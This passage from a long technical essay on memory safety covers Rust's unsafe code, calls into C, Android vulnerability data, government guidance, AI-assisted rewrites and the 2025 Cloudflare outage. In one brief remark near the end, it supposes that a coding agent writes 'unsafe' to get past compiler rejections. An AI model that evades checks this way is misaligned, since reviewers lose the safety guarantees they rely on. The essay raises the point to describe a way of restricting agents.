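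RustBelt's result holds only for verified libraries, a condition that later summaries sometimes drop. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026), for example, credits RustBelt with showing that safe code can't cause undefined behaviour even when it uses libraries that contain unsafe code. Most unsafe code has no such proof, and writing one requires a deep background in formal logic. Some of this gap may close soon, since *Kani* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking Rust code, lists a forthcoming paper on verifying the standard library.

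### How much Rust code depends on unsafe blocks

For *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (2020), Evans, Campbell and Soffa collected 15,097 packages in September 2018 from crates.io, the public collection of Rust libraries and programs. They marked every function that contained an unsafe block, then every function that called one of those, directly or indirectly. They assumed that standard library functions were safe unless labelled unsafe. The compiler can't always determine in advance which function a call will reach, so they did the analysis twice, once assuming that all such calls were safe and once assuming that none were.

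| Share of packages | All | Most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the keyword `unsafe` | 29% | 53% |
| Can reach unsafe code, if unclear calls are safe | 46% | 56% |
| Can reach unsafe code, if unclear calls are unsafe | 55% | 61% |

According to the study's abstract, the compiler can't fully check more than half of Rust libraries. For the whole collection, that holds only under the pessimistic assumption. Still, the `unsafe` keyword alone is a poor measure of how much unchecked code a program relies on. The average package depended on twelve others, and 38% of packages had no unsafe code of their own but depended on a package that did. Only 27% had no unsafe code in either the package itself or its dependencies.

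Java's Unsafe class showed the same pattern more clearly. Rust programmers use unsafe blocks far more often than Java programmers use Unsafe, but usually in small numbers. More than 90% of the packages had fewer than ten.

These figures measure how many packages rely on unchecked code, not how much of that code is wrong. A package counts as possibly unsafe even if the wrapper it calls is correct. The totals also depend heavily on trusting the standard library, since almost every Rust program uses vectors, which are implemented with unsafe code.

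The share of packages using the `unsafe` keyword doesn't seem to have grown since 2018. Zhou, Sun and Criswell (2023), in *Fast Summary-based Whole-program Analysis to Identify Unsafe Memory Accesses in Rust*, cite earlier estimates of 21 to 29%. In January 2023, Cui and colleagues found unsafe code in 21,506 of the 103,516 packages on crates.io, or 21%. They searched the text of the packages instead of compiling them, so their figure isn't strictly comparable with the 29% from 2018. But the collection had grown more than fivefold in the meantime, and the newer packages apparently used unsafe code no more often than the older ones.

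Programmers mostly say they use unsafe code because they have to. McCormack, Dougan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust*, interviewed 19 developers who regularly worked with it and then surveyed 160 who had dealt with it in some way. Survey respondents could give more than one reason, and 77% had used unsafe code because they knew of no safe alternative, 47% because it was faster or took less memory, and 18% because it was easier. Of those who knew of no alternative, about two thirds were usually certain that none existed. Of those who wanted speed, only 46% usually measured whether the unsafe version was faster.

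The respondents were volunteers from Rust forums and newsletters who averaged 14 years of software experience, and people who use unsafe code may overstate how much they need it. Even so, their answers support the explanation that safe languages have escape hatches because programmers need to do things the rules forbid. Reducing overhead was a secondary reason. Some participants removed run-time checks that they believed could never fail, and C programmers had long given the same justification for omitting checks.

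### Calls into C

Of the operations that the rules exclude, the most common is calling code in another language. In the survey, 70% of respondents had used unsafe code for this, and nine in ten of them had called C. McCormack and colleagues cite an older count in which about 45% of the unsafe functions that Rust packages offer to other code were links to foreign functions. In Evans and colleagues' data, only 22.5% of the calls to unsafe functions went to C. The two figures are compatible because a package may link to hundreds of C functions and call only a few.

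The compiler still checks most of the Rust code in an unsafe block, a reviewer can read it, and an interpreter called Miri can run it and report when it breaks the borrowing rule. None of this applies to C code called through a foreign function interface. The C compiler doesn't check ownership or lifetimes, and the Rust compiler has only a declaration of the C function's arguments and result, which the Rust programmer wrote or generated with a tool. The Rust compiler relies on this declaration even if it is wrong. About a third of the respondents who called foreign functions had come across a wrong declaration.

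In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a Rust program passes the address of a vector to a C function. The C function shares the program's memory and can write anywhere in it, so a bug there might change the vector's recorded size from 10 to 15. When safe Rust code later reads position 12, the position passes the check against the false size, and the program reads memory that doesn't belong to the vector. The crash or leak happens in safe code, perhaps long after the C function has finished.

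Valid C code can also break Rust's rules. A library may keep a copy of a pointer and use it again after the Rust loan has ended. One developer told McCormack and colleagues that it was difficult to find out whether a library does this, because it was often undocumented. C libraries also tend to specify thread safety for each function, while Rust specifies it for a whole type, so a C type that is only partly safe for threads has no natural equivalent in Rust. In an earlier study, McCormack and colleagues extended Miri to follow calls into foreign code and found 46 bugs in 37 packages, including one that the Rust project itself maintained.

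Rust programmers accept this hole because it lets them keep old code. Unlike Cyclone's fat pointers, a basic Rust reference is a single address, as in C, and a programmer can ask the compiler to arrange data the way C does. Developers can therefore replace one part of a large program with Rust and leave the rest alone, as those working on Linux and the Chromium browser have begun to do. The Rust part has no guarantee against errors in the old code. An AI agent that uses outside tools is in a similar position if its rules cover the request it sends but not what the tool does next.

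Hardware could enforce the rules in both Rust and C code. Yu and colleagues propose a processor design called CapsLock, in which every pointer is a capability that carries its own bounds and permissions. It works on machine instructions, so the source language doesn't matter. Earlier designs of this kind already stopped accesses outside an object's bounds, and CapsLock adds a version of Rust's borrowing rule. Whenever a program uses a pointer, the processor cancels any other pointers whose later use would conflict with it. If a C library has kept a copy of a borrowed pointer and the Rust owner then changes the data, the processor cancels the library's copy and reports an error the next time the library uses it.

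CapsLock exists only as a simulated processor. The simulation correctly ran 99.7% of the built-in tests of the 100 most popular Rust packages, so the rule seldom stops legitimate code. The researchers also found eight new bugs by running the tests of other packages, whose foreign code or assembly Miri couldn't handle. They had to modify the Rust compiler but not the C libraries. The simulation ran more than twice as fast as Miri, but developers often complain that Miri is slow. Without a real chip, nobody can tell whether the overhead would stay within the few per cent that makers of C programs have tolerated. CapsLock also can't detect an error until it occurs in a running program, so for now its main use would be in testing.

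### Whether anyone reviews the unsafe code

One view is that unsafe blocks void Rust's guarantee. The guarantee covers a whole program, and one wrong length in a library's unsafe code is enough to break it for everyone who calls that library. At least 46% of packages can reach code that the compiler hasn't checked, and the people who write such code aren't always confident about it. One of them told McCormack and colleagues, about the safe interfaces that library authors provide, "God knows if there's a hole in it."

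By that standard, however, no language in common use is memory-safe, because the runtimes of Java and Python also contain unchecked code. Rust has moved some of that code into libraries, where it is marked `unsafe` and anyone can inspect it. The value of this change depends on whether it makes the trusted base easier to check.

The other view is that unsafe blocks help because they show reviewers where to look. Cui and colleagues found 404 entries for Rust in a public database of vulnerabilities and traced 196 of them to unsafe code. About 87% of these came from misuse of the standard library's unsafe functions, a list short enough for a tool to search for. The largest group, 70 vulnerabilities, involved false promises that a type was safe to share between threads. A team at Georgia Tech had found 93% of that group with one tool, Rudra, which scans Rust code for a few known patterns. The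 tool's choice of patterns distorts the statistics, since other kinds of error may have been missed because nobody was looking for them. But Rudra's results are good evidence that marking exceptions reduces the work of searching, since a similar tool for C would have to check every pointer.

The `unsafe` keyword helps only if someone acts on it. Actix, a popular Rust framework for web servers, contained more than 100 unsound uses of unsafe code, according to Evans and colleagues. Although the keyword was visible in the source code, the Rust community found these uses only after a worried user posted about them online in 2018, and a year later it had fixed only some of them.

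Most programmers seem to rely on somebody else to check unsafe code. In McCormack and colleagues' survey, 88% of respondents checked the unsafe code in the libraries they used only sometimes or never, and a similar share seldom or never rewrote their own code to remove unsafe code. Proofs of the kind that RustBelt calls for were rarer still, since only ten of the 160 respondents had used any formal verification tool. The respondents were experienced and particularly interested in the subject, so the average Rust programmer probably checks less.

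Concentrating unsafe code is still useful, because a few careful reviewers can protect many programs. The most downloaded packages use unsafe code nearly twice as often as the rest, and a single review of one of them benefits everyone who depends on it. Google's later measurements for Android test the benefit more directly, because they count vulnerabilities instead of keywords. But programmers can't tell from Rust itself which libraries have been reviewed. Evans and colleagues wanted crates.io to put a badge on every package that contains unsafe code, map each package's unsafe dependencies, and list completed reviews. By 2023, separate tools could supply some of this information. About half of the survey's respondents had used an auditing tool, most often one that looks up known vulnerabilities, but only about one in nine had used cargo-geiger, which counts the unsafe code in a program's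 dependencies.

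## 2019 to 2026: measured results, official pressure and resistance

In 2019 Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company had fixed since 2006 were memory errors. The share had stayed near that level every year, although Windows had canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR for most of the period. A year later Google's Chrome team reported the same share among the browser's serious flaws. Advocates of safer languages have repeated both figures ever since. Both figures also appear in guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, next to a Mozilla count in which 32 of 34 serious bugs were memory errors.

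These figures cover only the flaws that somebody found. A memory error often crashes the program, which makes it easier for automated testing tools to detect than a flaw that shows a customer the wrong invoice but leaves the program running. The 70% may therefore overstate how common memory errors are among all flaws. Data on real attacks provide a partial check, since attackers use whatever works. Google (2024) estimated that memory errors made up 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws that the developer hasn't yet fixed.

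After the Morris worm, people could still treat a missing check as one programmer's mistake. That was harder to believe after the percentage had stayed the same for 12 years at a company with plenty of money for training and testing. CISA still recommends training, but only as an interim measure until a manufacturer has stronger technical controls.

### Why Android moved only its new code

From about 2019, Google shifted new development on Android, its phone operating system, to memory-safe languages, at first Java and its relative Kotlin and later Rust as well. It left most of the existing C and C++ code alone. In *A practical guide to transitioning to MSLs* (memory-safe languages), Vander Stoep (2025) argues that this approach is enough for a dramatic improvement and that nobody needs a "daunting" rewrite lasting years.

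The argument depends on how flaws disappear. Testers and outside researchers keep finding flaws in old code, and developers fix them. If people are equally likely to find any remaining flaw in any given year, the number left after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

where N₀ is the number at the start and *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for half of them to go. In 2024 Google's engineers estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. That corresponds to a half-life of between 1.7 and 2.8 years.

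Suppose a system has 1,000 hidden memory flaws with a half-life of 2.5 years, and new C++ code has so far added flaws as fast as people removed them, about 277 a year. The number found each year would then stay level, which fits Watson and colleagues' observation that the rate of memory vulnerabilities has been roughly constant for over two decades. The table compares four policies from that starting point.

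| Policy | At once | After 2.5 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep writing new code in C++ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite half the old code, keep writing new code in C++ | 500 | 750 | 875 | 969 |
| Write half the new code in a safe language | 1,000 | 750 | 625 | 531 |
| Write all the new code in a safe language | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 63 |

The rewrite looks best on the first day, but its benefit shrinks over time because new flaws keep being added. A real rewrite would do worse, since it would take years and the oldest code has the fewest flaws per line.

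The argument is weakest in assuming that every flaw is equally easy to find. Some flaws are in code that rarely runs and can survive for decades. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) provides some evidence of how many the usual tools miss. It compares two systems Google uses to look for vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, which runs a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures, and BigSleep is an AI system. In six months BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, and only a quarter of the bugs were the same. A later experiment put the potential overlap at about 60%, which still leaves many flaws that only one method could find.

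So well-tested code probably still had more flaws than a half-life from the fuzzing era would suggest, though developers change V8 constantly and some of the 45 may have been new. AI should also shorten the half-life. If it fell to one year, only 31 of the 1,000 flaws would be left after five years. Users would benefit only if maintainers ran these tools before attackers did.

### What Android measured

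Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the drop in share was not just due to other flaws becoming more common. This happened while most of the old C and C++ was still in place. Google was also improving its testing and other defences during those years, so the change of language may not explain the whole decline.

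According to Vander Stoep's post, Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million.

The estimate rests on a single flaw, but chance alone can't explain the difference from C and C++. If flaws occur independently, a true average of more than about 5.6 in 5 million lines would give less than a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. The upper limit is therefore roughly 1.1 flaws per million lines, about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure.

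Undiscovered flaws are a bigger worry, because the Rust code is young and researchers have had much longer to search the C++. But even if nine out of ten memory flaws in the Rust code were still hidden, the true density would be 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than the density already found in C and C++. Rust may also be used for different jobs in Android, with more of the risky old media and driver code written in C and C++. It is hard to see how that could account for a factor of several hundred. The exact ratio of 1,000 is unreliable, but the Rust code does have far fewer memory flaws per line.

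About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C++, they should contain about 200 memory flaws, but Google had found only one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why, but he suggests that most of Rust's checks stay on inside the block, that a safe wrapper lets a reviewer judge the code locally, and that unsafe blocks get extra scrutiny. The last reason may not apply elsewhere, since most of the Rust programmers McCormack and colleagues surveyed seldom checked the unsafe code in their libraries.

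Google also found that Rust made its developers faster. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. Medium and large Rust changes were also rolled back, or undone after entering the shared code, about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The comparison covers only Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so the differences are unlikely to be simply the result of Rust attracting better programmers.

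I would trust these results less than the vulnerability figures.

Rust changes more often go into new components, while C++ changes more often touch old code that many other parts of the system depend on, where a mistake is more likely to break something. The charts also have no units, so "four times lower" could mean 2% against 8% or 0.2% against 0.8%. Vander Stoep works for Google and has argued for the switch to Rust for years. Still, the result weakens the objection that a safe language slows developers at first and saves time only later, because Google's developers apparently saved time during code review itself.

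### The near-miss in CrabbyAVIF

The one flaw Google found was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for reading images in the AVIF format. The library could write past the end of a buffer, much as the Morris worm had made `fingerd` do. Google caught the error before any public release, but gave it a vulnerability number, CVE-2025-48530, so the fix would get priority.

An attacker could not have exploited the overflow on a phone with Android's standard memory allocator, Scudo. An allocator assigns blocks of memory to programs. Scudo surrounds large blocks with guard pages, which programs cannot access, so an overflow that runs past the end of a block into a guard page crashes the program. The crash also helped engineers notice the problem, but the crash report didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed them down.

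Scudo, a partial defence of the kind developers built for C, stopped an error in Rust. It is only Android's default, and Vander Stoep says Google is still working with phone makers to make it mandatory. He rightly counts the flaw against Rust even though Scudo stopped it. Google has also improved its crash reports and is preparing a course on unsafe code for its developers.

A month after his post, the Linux kernel's developers issued their first vulnerability number for Rust code. The flaw was in a Rust version of Binder, the part of Android that passes messages between programs. A comment beside an unsafe block explained why it was safe to remove an item from a list, but the programmer had missed a case where another thread could be changing the same list. This corrupted pointers and caused a crash. Adding this flaw to Google's total would double the estimate to 0.4 vulnerabilities per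 million lines.

### Official advice and the call for standards

In November 2022 the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised organisations to move from C and C++ to memory-safe languages where they could. A year later CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom asked software company executives to publish roadmaps explaining how they would eliminate memory vulnerabilities from their products, and to name the senior staff responsible. The agencies' advice on where to begin was close to Google's practice. They recommended that companies start with new and small projects, then replace self-contained parts, running the old and new versions side by side until their results agree.

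In October 2024 CISA and the FBI added a deadline to their advice. They described it as dangerous for a product used in critical infrastructure to contain memory-unsafe code if its maker had not published a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026. The advice was voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline broke no law and faced no penalty from the agencies. The Ada mandate, by contrast, had been formally binding, although managers evaded it. Two officials who had led the campaign at CISA left the agency in April 2025, before the deadline.

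The NSA's advice probably caused little of the adoption that followed. Google had begun moving Android to memory-safe languages about three years earlier, for its own reasons. The advice may have mattered more to companies with less expertise, which could now cite an official recommendation when they asked for money.

Watson and colleagues think governments lack a more basic tool, because the industry has no standard terms for how strong a memory protection is or how much of a system it covers. Without them, a buyer has no agreed way to ask for a memory-safe product in a contract, a regulator can't write a rule, an insurer can't set a price, and a vendor that has done the work can't prove it to customers. They sketch rules that a standard would make possible. A phone's operating system might need at least partial protection of its pointers within five years and strong memory safety within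 15. Wireless access points and cars shipped after 2034 would need strong memory safety throughout.

They want the standard to specify the result and leave the method open, so that a vendor could meet it by using Rust or by running C on CHERI. CHERI is a processor design whose pointers carry their own bounds, as CapsLock's do, and the British government and industry have put £187 million into it and related work. Watson leads the CHERI project, so a neutral standard would suit him better than a rule in favor of Rust. A neutral standard would also avoid one mistake of the Ada mandate, which named a language and left projects stuck with whatever tools it had.

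Hamed Okhravi, another co-author, expects full adoption to take decades. In MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025), he proposes starting with the most critical parts of a system, such as a fighter jet's flight controls, which might become memory-safe within about five years.

### The case for staying with C++

Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed C++, objected to the NSA's advice soon after it appeared. He complained that the agency treated C and C++ as one language and judged it by its oldest coding practices. Modern C++ has vectors that store their own length and pointers that free memory automatically. He also thought the agency was wrong to equate safety with memory safety.

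His alternative is safety profiles, which are named sets of rules that the programmer asks the compiler to enforce on part of a program. A bounds profile, for example, would forbid arithmetic on raw pointers and require a check on each array access. Programmers could adopt profiles one file at a time and suspend a rule for a marked statement, an escape hatch like Rust's. They would not need a new language or a foreign function interface to call their existing C++ code.

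The best argument for this approach comes from the same arithmetic that favors writing new code in Rust. If only new code changes language, the 1,000 flaws in the old code still have to be found by people. A compiler that adds checks to the old code protects against some of those flaws as soon as someone recompiles it. Google has done this with a hardened version of its C++ standard library, which adds bounds checks to the standard data structures, according to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* Google measured an average slowdown of 0.3% across its services and found more than 1,000 bugs in the process.

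That overhead is far below the 5 to 10% that Szekeres and colleagues gave as the limit for C programs, and the 60% of Baggy Bounds Checking. The checks add so little overhead partly because compilers have become better at removing unnecessary ones, and partly because the checks cover less. They apply when a program uses a standard vector or string, but not when it follows a raw pointer.

By Google's count, out-of-bounds errors made up about 40% of the memory errors in known real attacks over a decade. If the 1,000 hidden flaws had the same mix and the checks caught every out-of-bounds error, recompiling would immediately turn 400 possible takeovers into crashes. Moving all new code to Rust would take nearly two years to remove as many flaws. The library's actual benefit is smaller because of the raw pointers, but the library adds very little overhead.

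Temporal errors are harder to prevent in C++. About half of Chrome's serious memory errors came from using memory after the program had freed it, and bounds checks don't stop those. Rust's compiler catches them because a function's declaration states how long its references must remain valid, which an ordinary C++ declaration doesn't. In 2024 Sean Baxter, a compiler developer, proposed adding Rust's borrowing rules to C++ and argued that profiles could not prevent these errors without them. But his proposal required programmers to rewrite their code in a new style, and the same requirement had put programmers off Cyclone.

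In February 2025 Stroustrup asked the C++ standards committee to act urgently and mentioned the American government's 2026 date. The committee did not put profiles into C++26, the next version of the standard, but it adopted a hardened library.

Hardware may help old code more than either proposal. Some Arm processors have memory tagging, which gives each block of memory a tag and stops the program if it tries to access the block through a pointer with a different tag. This catches many temporal errors as well as spatial ones, and CISA cites Arm's estimate that it slows programs by 1 to 2%. But tags can match by accident, so Watson and colleagues class the technique as a partial defence. Stroustrup's side is right that existing C++ needs protection and that better compilers can provide much of it with little overhead. That is a much weaker argument for writing new code in C++, and Google,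 which hardened its library, increasingly writes its new code in Rust.

### Who maintains Rust code in Linux

The Linux kernel accepted its first Rust code in October 2022, and the dispute that followed was mostly about who would do the extra maintenance. Drivers written in Rust call the kernel's internal C functions through Rust wrappers. Kernel developers often change these functions, and by custom whoever changes one also repairs all the code that depends on it. A developer who knows only C and changes a function with a Rust wrapper must therefore learn some Rust or wait for help.

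At a conference in May 2024, Ted Ts'o, who maintains one of the Linux kernel's main file systems, told the Rust developers that they would not force everyone to learn Rust. Wedson Almeida Filho, a leader of the project to bring Rust into the kernel, resigned that summer and blamed "nontechnical nonsense". Early in 2025, Christoph Hellwig refused to accept a Rust wrapper for functions he maintained that let devices read and write memory directly. The Rust developers had kept the wrapper out of his directory and offered to maintain it themselves. Hellwig replied that a kernel in two languages would become impossible to maintain.

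His objection deserves more sympathy than it usually got. An offer to maintain code lasts only until the volunteer who made it leaves, as Almeida Filho had just done. If the Rust developers lost interest, the C maintainers would inherit code they couldn't read. But letting a maintainer veto any code that used a common function would have kept Rust out of most drivers, where it had the most to offer.

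In February 2025 Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on the Linux kernel, ruled that maintainers who don't want to deal with Rust don't have to, but that they control only their own code and can't decide who uses it. In December 2025 the kernel's senior developers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment.

Other large C projects have also kept their C code and added Rust beside it. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) lists Linux, Windows, Android and Git as examples. In October 2026 systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, began to allow Rust for new components only, with no plan to rewrite its existing C. According to OpenNET's *В systemd добавлена возможность разработки компонентов на языке Rust* (2026), the build process generates the Rust declarations from the C header files, so C developers don't have to update them by hand. A small test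 program was 32 KB in Rust and 20 KB in C.

### AI translation of old code

All these arrangements assume that rewriting old code takes too much work. With AI, the writing itself now takes very little. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes one of the best-documented cases, in which the company used AI to help rewrite giflib in Rust. giflib is a C library that has read GIF images since 1989 and is now in browsers, phones and game consoles. Its developers call it very mature code that needs only occasional small fixes.

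The Taiwanese news report *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) briefly summarizes the method. Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave the library's roughly 3,000 lines to the Gemini model and asked for a Rust version with the same external interface, so that existing C programs could still call it. People had to correct the draft's handling of ownership and lifetimes, especially at the foreign function interface.

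The engineers then ran both versions on the same files and had Gemini repair the differences. The two had to produce identical output for more than 30 million real GIFs, about 10,000 for every line of C. Six days of fuzzing added 200 million more runs. These tests revealed that the original C code mishandled an unusual case when decompressing images and could write outside a block of memory.

Outside researchers reported the second fault separately. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26740* (2026) rates its severity 8.2 out of 10. Google was already using the Rust version by the time the fault became public. An earlier patch had introduced the fault, so even a library that hardly changes can gain new flaws. The half-life therefore applies only to code that nobody changes.

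The Rust version ran about as fast as the C version. Google then removed the sandbox that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which shortened the slowest response times but also removed a second layer of defence. The Rust library still has an interface with C, where Gemini's draft had needed the most correction, and in CrabbyAVIF a second layer made the error harmless. Google may well have judged the risk correctly for 3,000 lines with so many tests, but the same decision would be harder to defend for a large library with few tests.

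Translation also works on a much larger scale. AI agents took 11 days to move Bun, a system for running JavaScript and TypeScript, to Rust from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Bun had 535,000 lines of Zig. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains that he wanted compiler errors in place of a style guide because many of Bun's bugs involved freeing memory too early, twice or never. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since June 2026 and that hardly anyone noticed a difference, apart from a 10% faster start on Linux.

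The estimated cost in AI usage was $165,000, or about 31 cents a line. The industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines is $1,000 a line, about 3,000 times as much. The figures aren't equivalent, because the 31 cents exclude staff time and Bun already had a test suite with a million checks. Anthropic also had a strong interest in the project's success, since it owns Bun and, as Bun (2026) discloses, Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model. But the difference is so large that the project could have needed a great deal of staff time and still have cost less per line than the industry estimate.

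Older results were less impressive. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on translating 2,653 C programs into Rust. The best, GPT-4o from 2024, translated 54% successfully, and 80% after repeated attempts to repair its mistakes. Current models are far better. The paper also found that some kinds of vulnerability in the C code survived in the Rust. That finding is less likely to go out of date, because a faithful translation reproduces the original's faulty logic.

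Tests can't prove that two programs agree on every possible input. Engineers at Runtime Verification, a company that proves properties of software, used fuzzing to compare a piece of the Linux kernel's C code with a Rust version, then translated the Rust into Lean to prove that it was safe on all inputs. RustBelt requires this kind of proof for unsafe code, and it used to be too laborious for ordinary projects.

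Larger plans have followed these results. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to secure 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030, starting with widely used libraries that have too few maintainers. The US Defense Department's research agency has a programme, TRACTOR, to translate C to Rust automatically. In October 2026, iMagazine's *Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google's agents were rewriting Zircon, an operating-system kernel, in Rust.

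Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, is unimpressed by the speed of AI rewrites. Curl is a C program and library for transferring data that a vast number of other programs use, and two AI-made Rust versions of it appeared in 2026. The makers of one say it cost $8,600. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026), Stenberg points out that the models had trained on curl's code for years and had thousands of test cases to work towards. He says writing the code once was never the hard part. Curl is the product of many years of decisions and user complaints, and somebody has to keep making the decisions. Hellwig had raised the same problem in Linux, and it is most serious for the neglected libraries in Bradley and Sastry's plan. If a library's only maintainer can't read the Rust version, it is of little use unless AI also takes over the maintenance.

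### Why agents suit strict languages

AI is also changing which language people choose for new code. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Niko Matsakis (2026), one of Rust's main designers, quotes David Tolnay's report that engineers at Meta had written twice as much Rust so far that year as in the previous nine years combined. Matsakis thinks Rust is a particularly good fit for AI agents, though he admits that people would expect him to say so.

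His main reason is that tests are an unreliable check on an agent's work. In his experience, an agent's code passes the first few tests and then does something bizarre on the next because the agent misunderstood the logic. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, while the type checker examines all the code. He adds that agents are good at the fine adjustments to memory use and speed that Rust allows.

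His argument fits GitHub's explanation for TypeScript's growth, that types provide a quick check on code written by AI. Meta's figures are weaker support, because agents produce more code in every language and TypeScript grew even faster at Meta, by 1,200% in a year, although its checker is deliberately unsound. Popularity and quick compiler feedback may matter more than strictness.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that Rust is perfect for agents because code that compiles is approximately correct. Matsakis sees some truth in that but thinks type systems have inherent limits, since they can rule out certain errors without showing that a program does what its user wanted. For example, Botmonster Tech reports 44 security advisories for Ubuntu's new Rust versions of basic commands such as `cp` and `rm`, and none of the advisories concerned a memory error.

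An agent can also write `unsafe` when the compiler rejects its code. Rust gives a team more control over this than TypeScript gives over `any`, because one line at the top of a package makes the compiler reject every unsafe block in it. The team can let agents write freely in packages with that line and keep the unsafe code in a few others that people review. Translated libraries such as giflib can't apply the restriction throughout, because they still have to exchange pointers with C.

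## 2025 and 2026: what the guarantees leave out, and faults in the checkers

A team that bans unsafe blocks from a Rust package removes the main way to bypass Rust's safety checks, but the package can still fail in two ways. It may cause a kind of harm that Rust's guarantees don't cover, or the compiler and standard library, which the team has to trust, may have faults. Prominent cases of both occurred in 2025 and 2026, and AI models found many of the faults in the trusted code.

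### Rules that belong to one program

In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) separates universal properties such as memory safety, which every program should have, from arbitrary ones, which depend on what the program is for. A rule that each voter can vote only once is arbitrary in this sense, and no language designer could have built it into a compiler in advance.

In the earlier to-do list example, a bad index in an unsafe language could show a user part of someone else's list. A server in Java or safe Rust can leak the same list if it fetches whichever list number the user asks for and the programmer forgot to check who owns it. Every memory access in that program is valid, and the types are right because all users' lists have the same type. A programmer can get some help from the compiler, for instance by making the function that fetches a list require a value that only the permission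 check can create. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and the check can still be wrong.

Mistakes of this kind are called logic bugs. They are hard to find automatically because the program usually keeps running, so a fuzzer has no crash to detect. It needs an oracle, an independent way to tell a wrong result from a right one. In the conference talk *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, Drescher (2026) attributes the growing interest in logic bugs to the spread of memory-safe languages.

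Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using a language model to find them. In code review, the model read the source and tested its suspicions. In an informal proof, it tried to argue that the code always obeyed some rule and looked for the place where the argument failed. The other two methods combined the model with a fuzzer or with symbolic execution, a technique that follows a program using symbols in place of particular values. The test set was 21 known bugs, eight of them from image-png, a Rust library. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives these results for the model Claude Mythos 5:

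| Method | Bugs found from source code alone | Bugs found when also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading, 2 confirmed by the tool |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Informal proof found 8 of the 21 bugs without the rule and all 21 once the researchers supplied it, so the hard part was mostly working out what the program was supposed to do. The bugs were already public, and the models may have been trained on some of them, but that wouldn't explain why the rule made such a difference. Newer models are better at inferring the rule themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs by code review without help, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

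Code review also found new bugs, including one in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. Caliptra's firmware is written largely in Rust. The bug could have let a compromised part of a chip run unverified firmware.

### The Cloudflare outage

On 18 November 2025, visitors to many websites that used Cloudflare got error pages. Cloudflare's servers carry traffic between visitors and roughly a fifth of all websites. According to the company, the trouble started with a change to database permissions.

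One part of Cloudflare's software estimates how likely each request is to come from a bot. Its model uses a list of features, which are characteristics of a request, and Cloudflare sent its servers a fresh list every five minutes. After the permissions change, the query that built the list returned duplicate rows. The software had reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the new list had more than 200.

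A Rust function that can fail usually returns a `Result`, which holds either the value or an error, and the programmer has to write something for both cases. The quickest thing to write is `unwrap`, which takes the value if there is one and panics if there isn't. In simplified form, Cloudflare's code did this:

```rust
let features = load_features(&file).unwrap();
```

The loading function correctly returned an error because the list was too long, and `unwrap` turned that error into a panic. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. It did this because only part of the database had changed, so some of the lists generated every five minutes were good and others were bad. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

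Rust behaved as designed. A C program with no check might have written the extra features past the end of the reserved memory and continued with corrupted data, which is worse than stopping if an attacker can influence the list. But this list came from Cloudflare, and the sensible response was to keep using the previous one. Rust's rules gave the compiler no way to check for that. The compiler required the programmer to handle the error, and calling `unwrap` satisfied that requirement, much as using `any` satisfies TypeScript's checker.

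Cloudflare's older software, still in use for some customers, didn't panic but gave every request a bot score of zero. That score marked all visitors as probable bots, so customers who blocked bots turned away real people. Memory safety doesn't prevent this failure either, and the failure would have been harder to notice if it had happened alone.

### Malicious packages

In August 2026 an attacker compromised arrayref, a small Rust package that lets a program treat part of an array as a fixed-length array. Like Java's Unsafe class, it reaches applications mostly through other libraries. But the risks of Unsafe came from careless code rather than an attacker, and Java's checks at least covered everything outside the Unsafe calls.

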